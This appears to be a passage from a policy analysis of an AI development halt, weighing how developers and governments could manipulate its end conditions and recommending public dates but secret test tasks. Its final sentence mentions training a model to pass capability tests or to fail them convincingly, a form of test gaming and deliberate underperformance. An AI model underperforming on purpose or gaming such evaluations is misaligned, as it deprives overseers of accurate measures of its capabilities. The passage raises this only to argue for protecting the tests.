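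Governments and developers can manipulate some conditions for ending the halt. If the halt ends only when a foreign model passes the frontier, the Hangzhou developer can prolong it for American developers by keeping its best model unreleased. If the halt ends when partners fail to join, a government that wants it to collapse can simply refuse to join. The fixed expiry date protects against the first tactic, because the halt lapses even if no one detects the hidden model. There is no good protection against the second, though the refusal would at least be public.

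On balance, the government should publish the dates and the grounds for renewal so that companies, courts and allies can plan around them. It should keep the test tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass them or to fail them convincingly.
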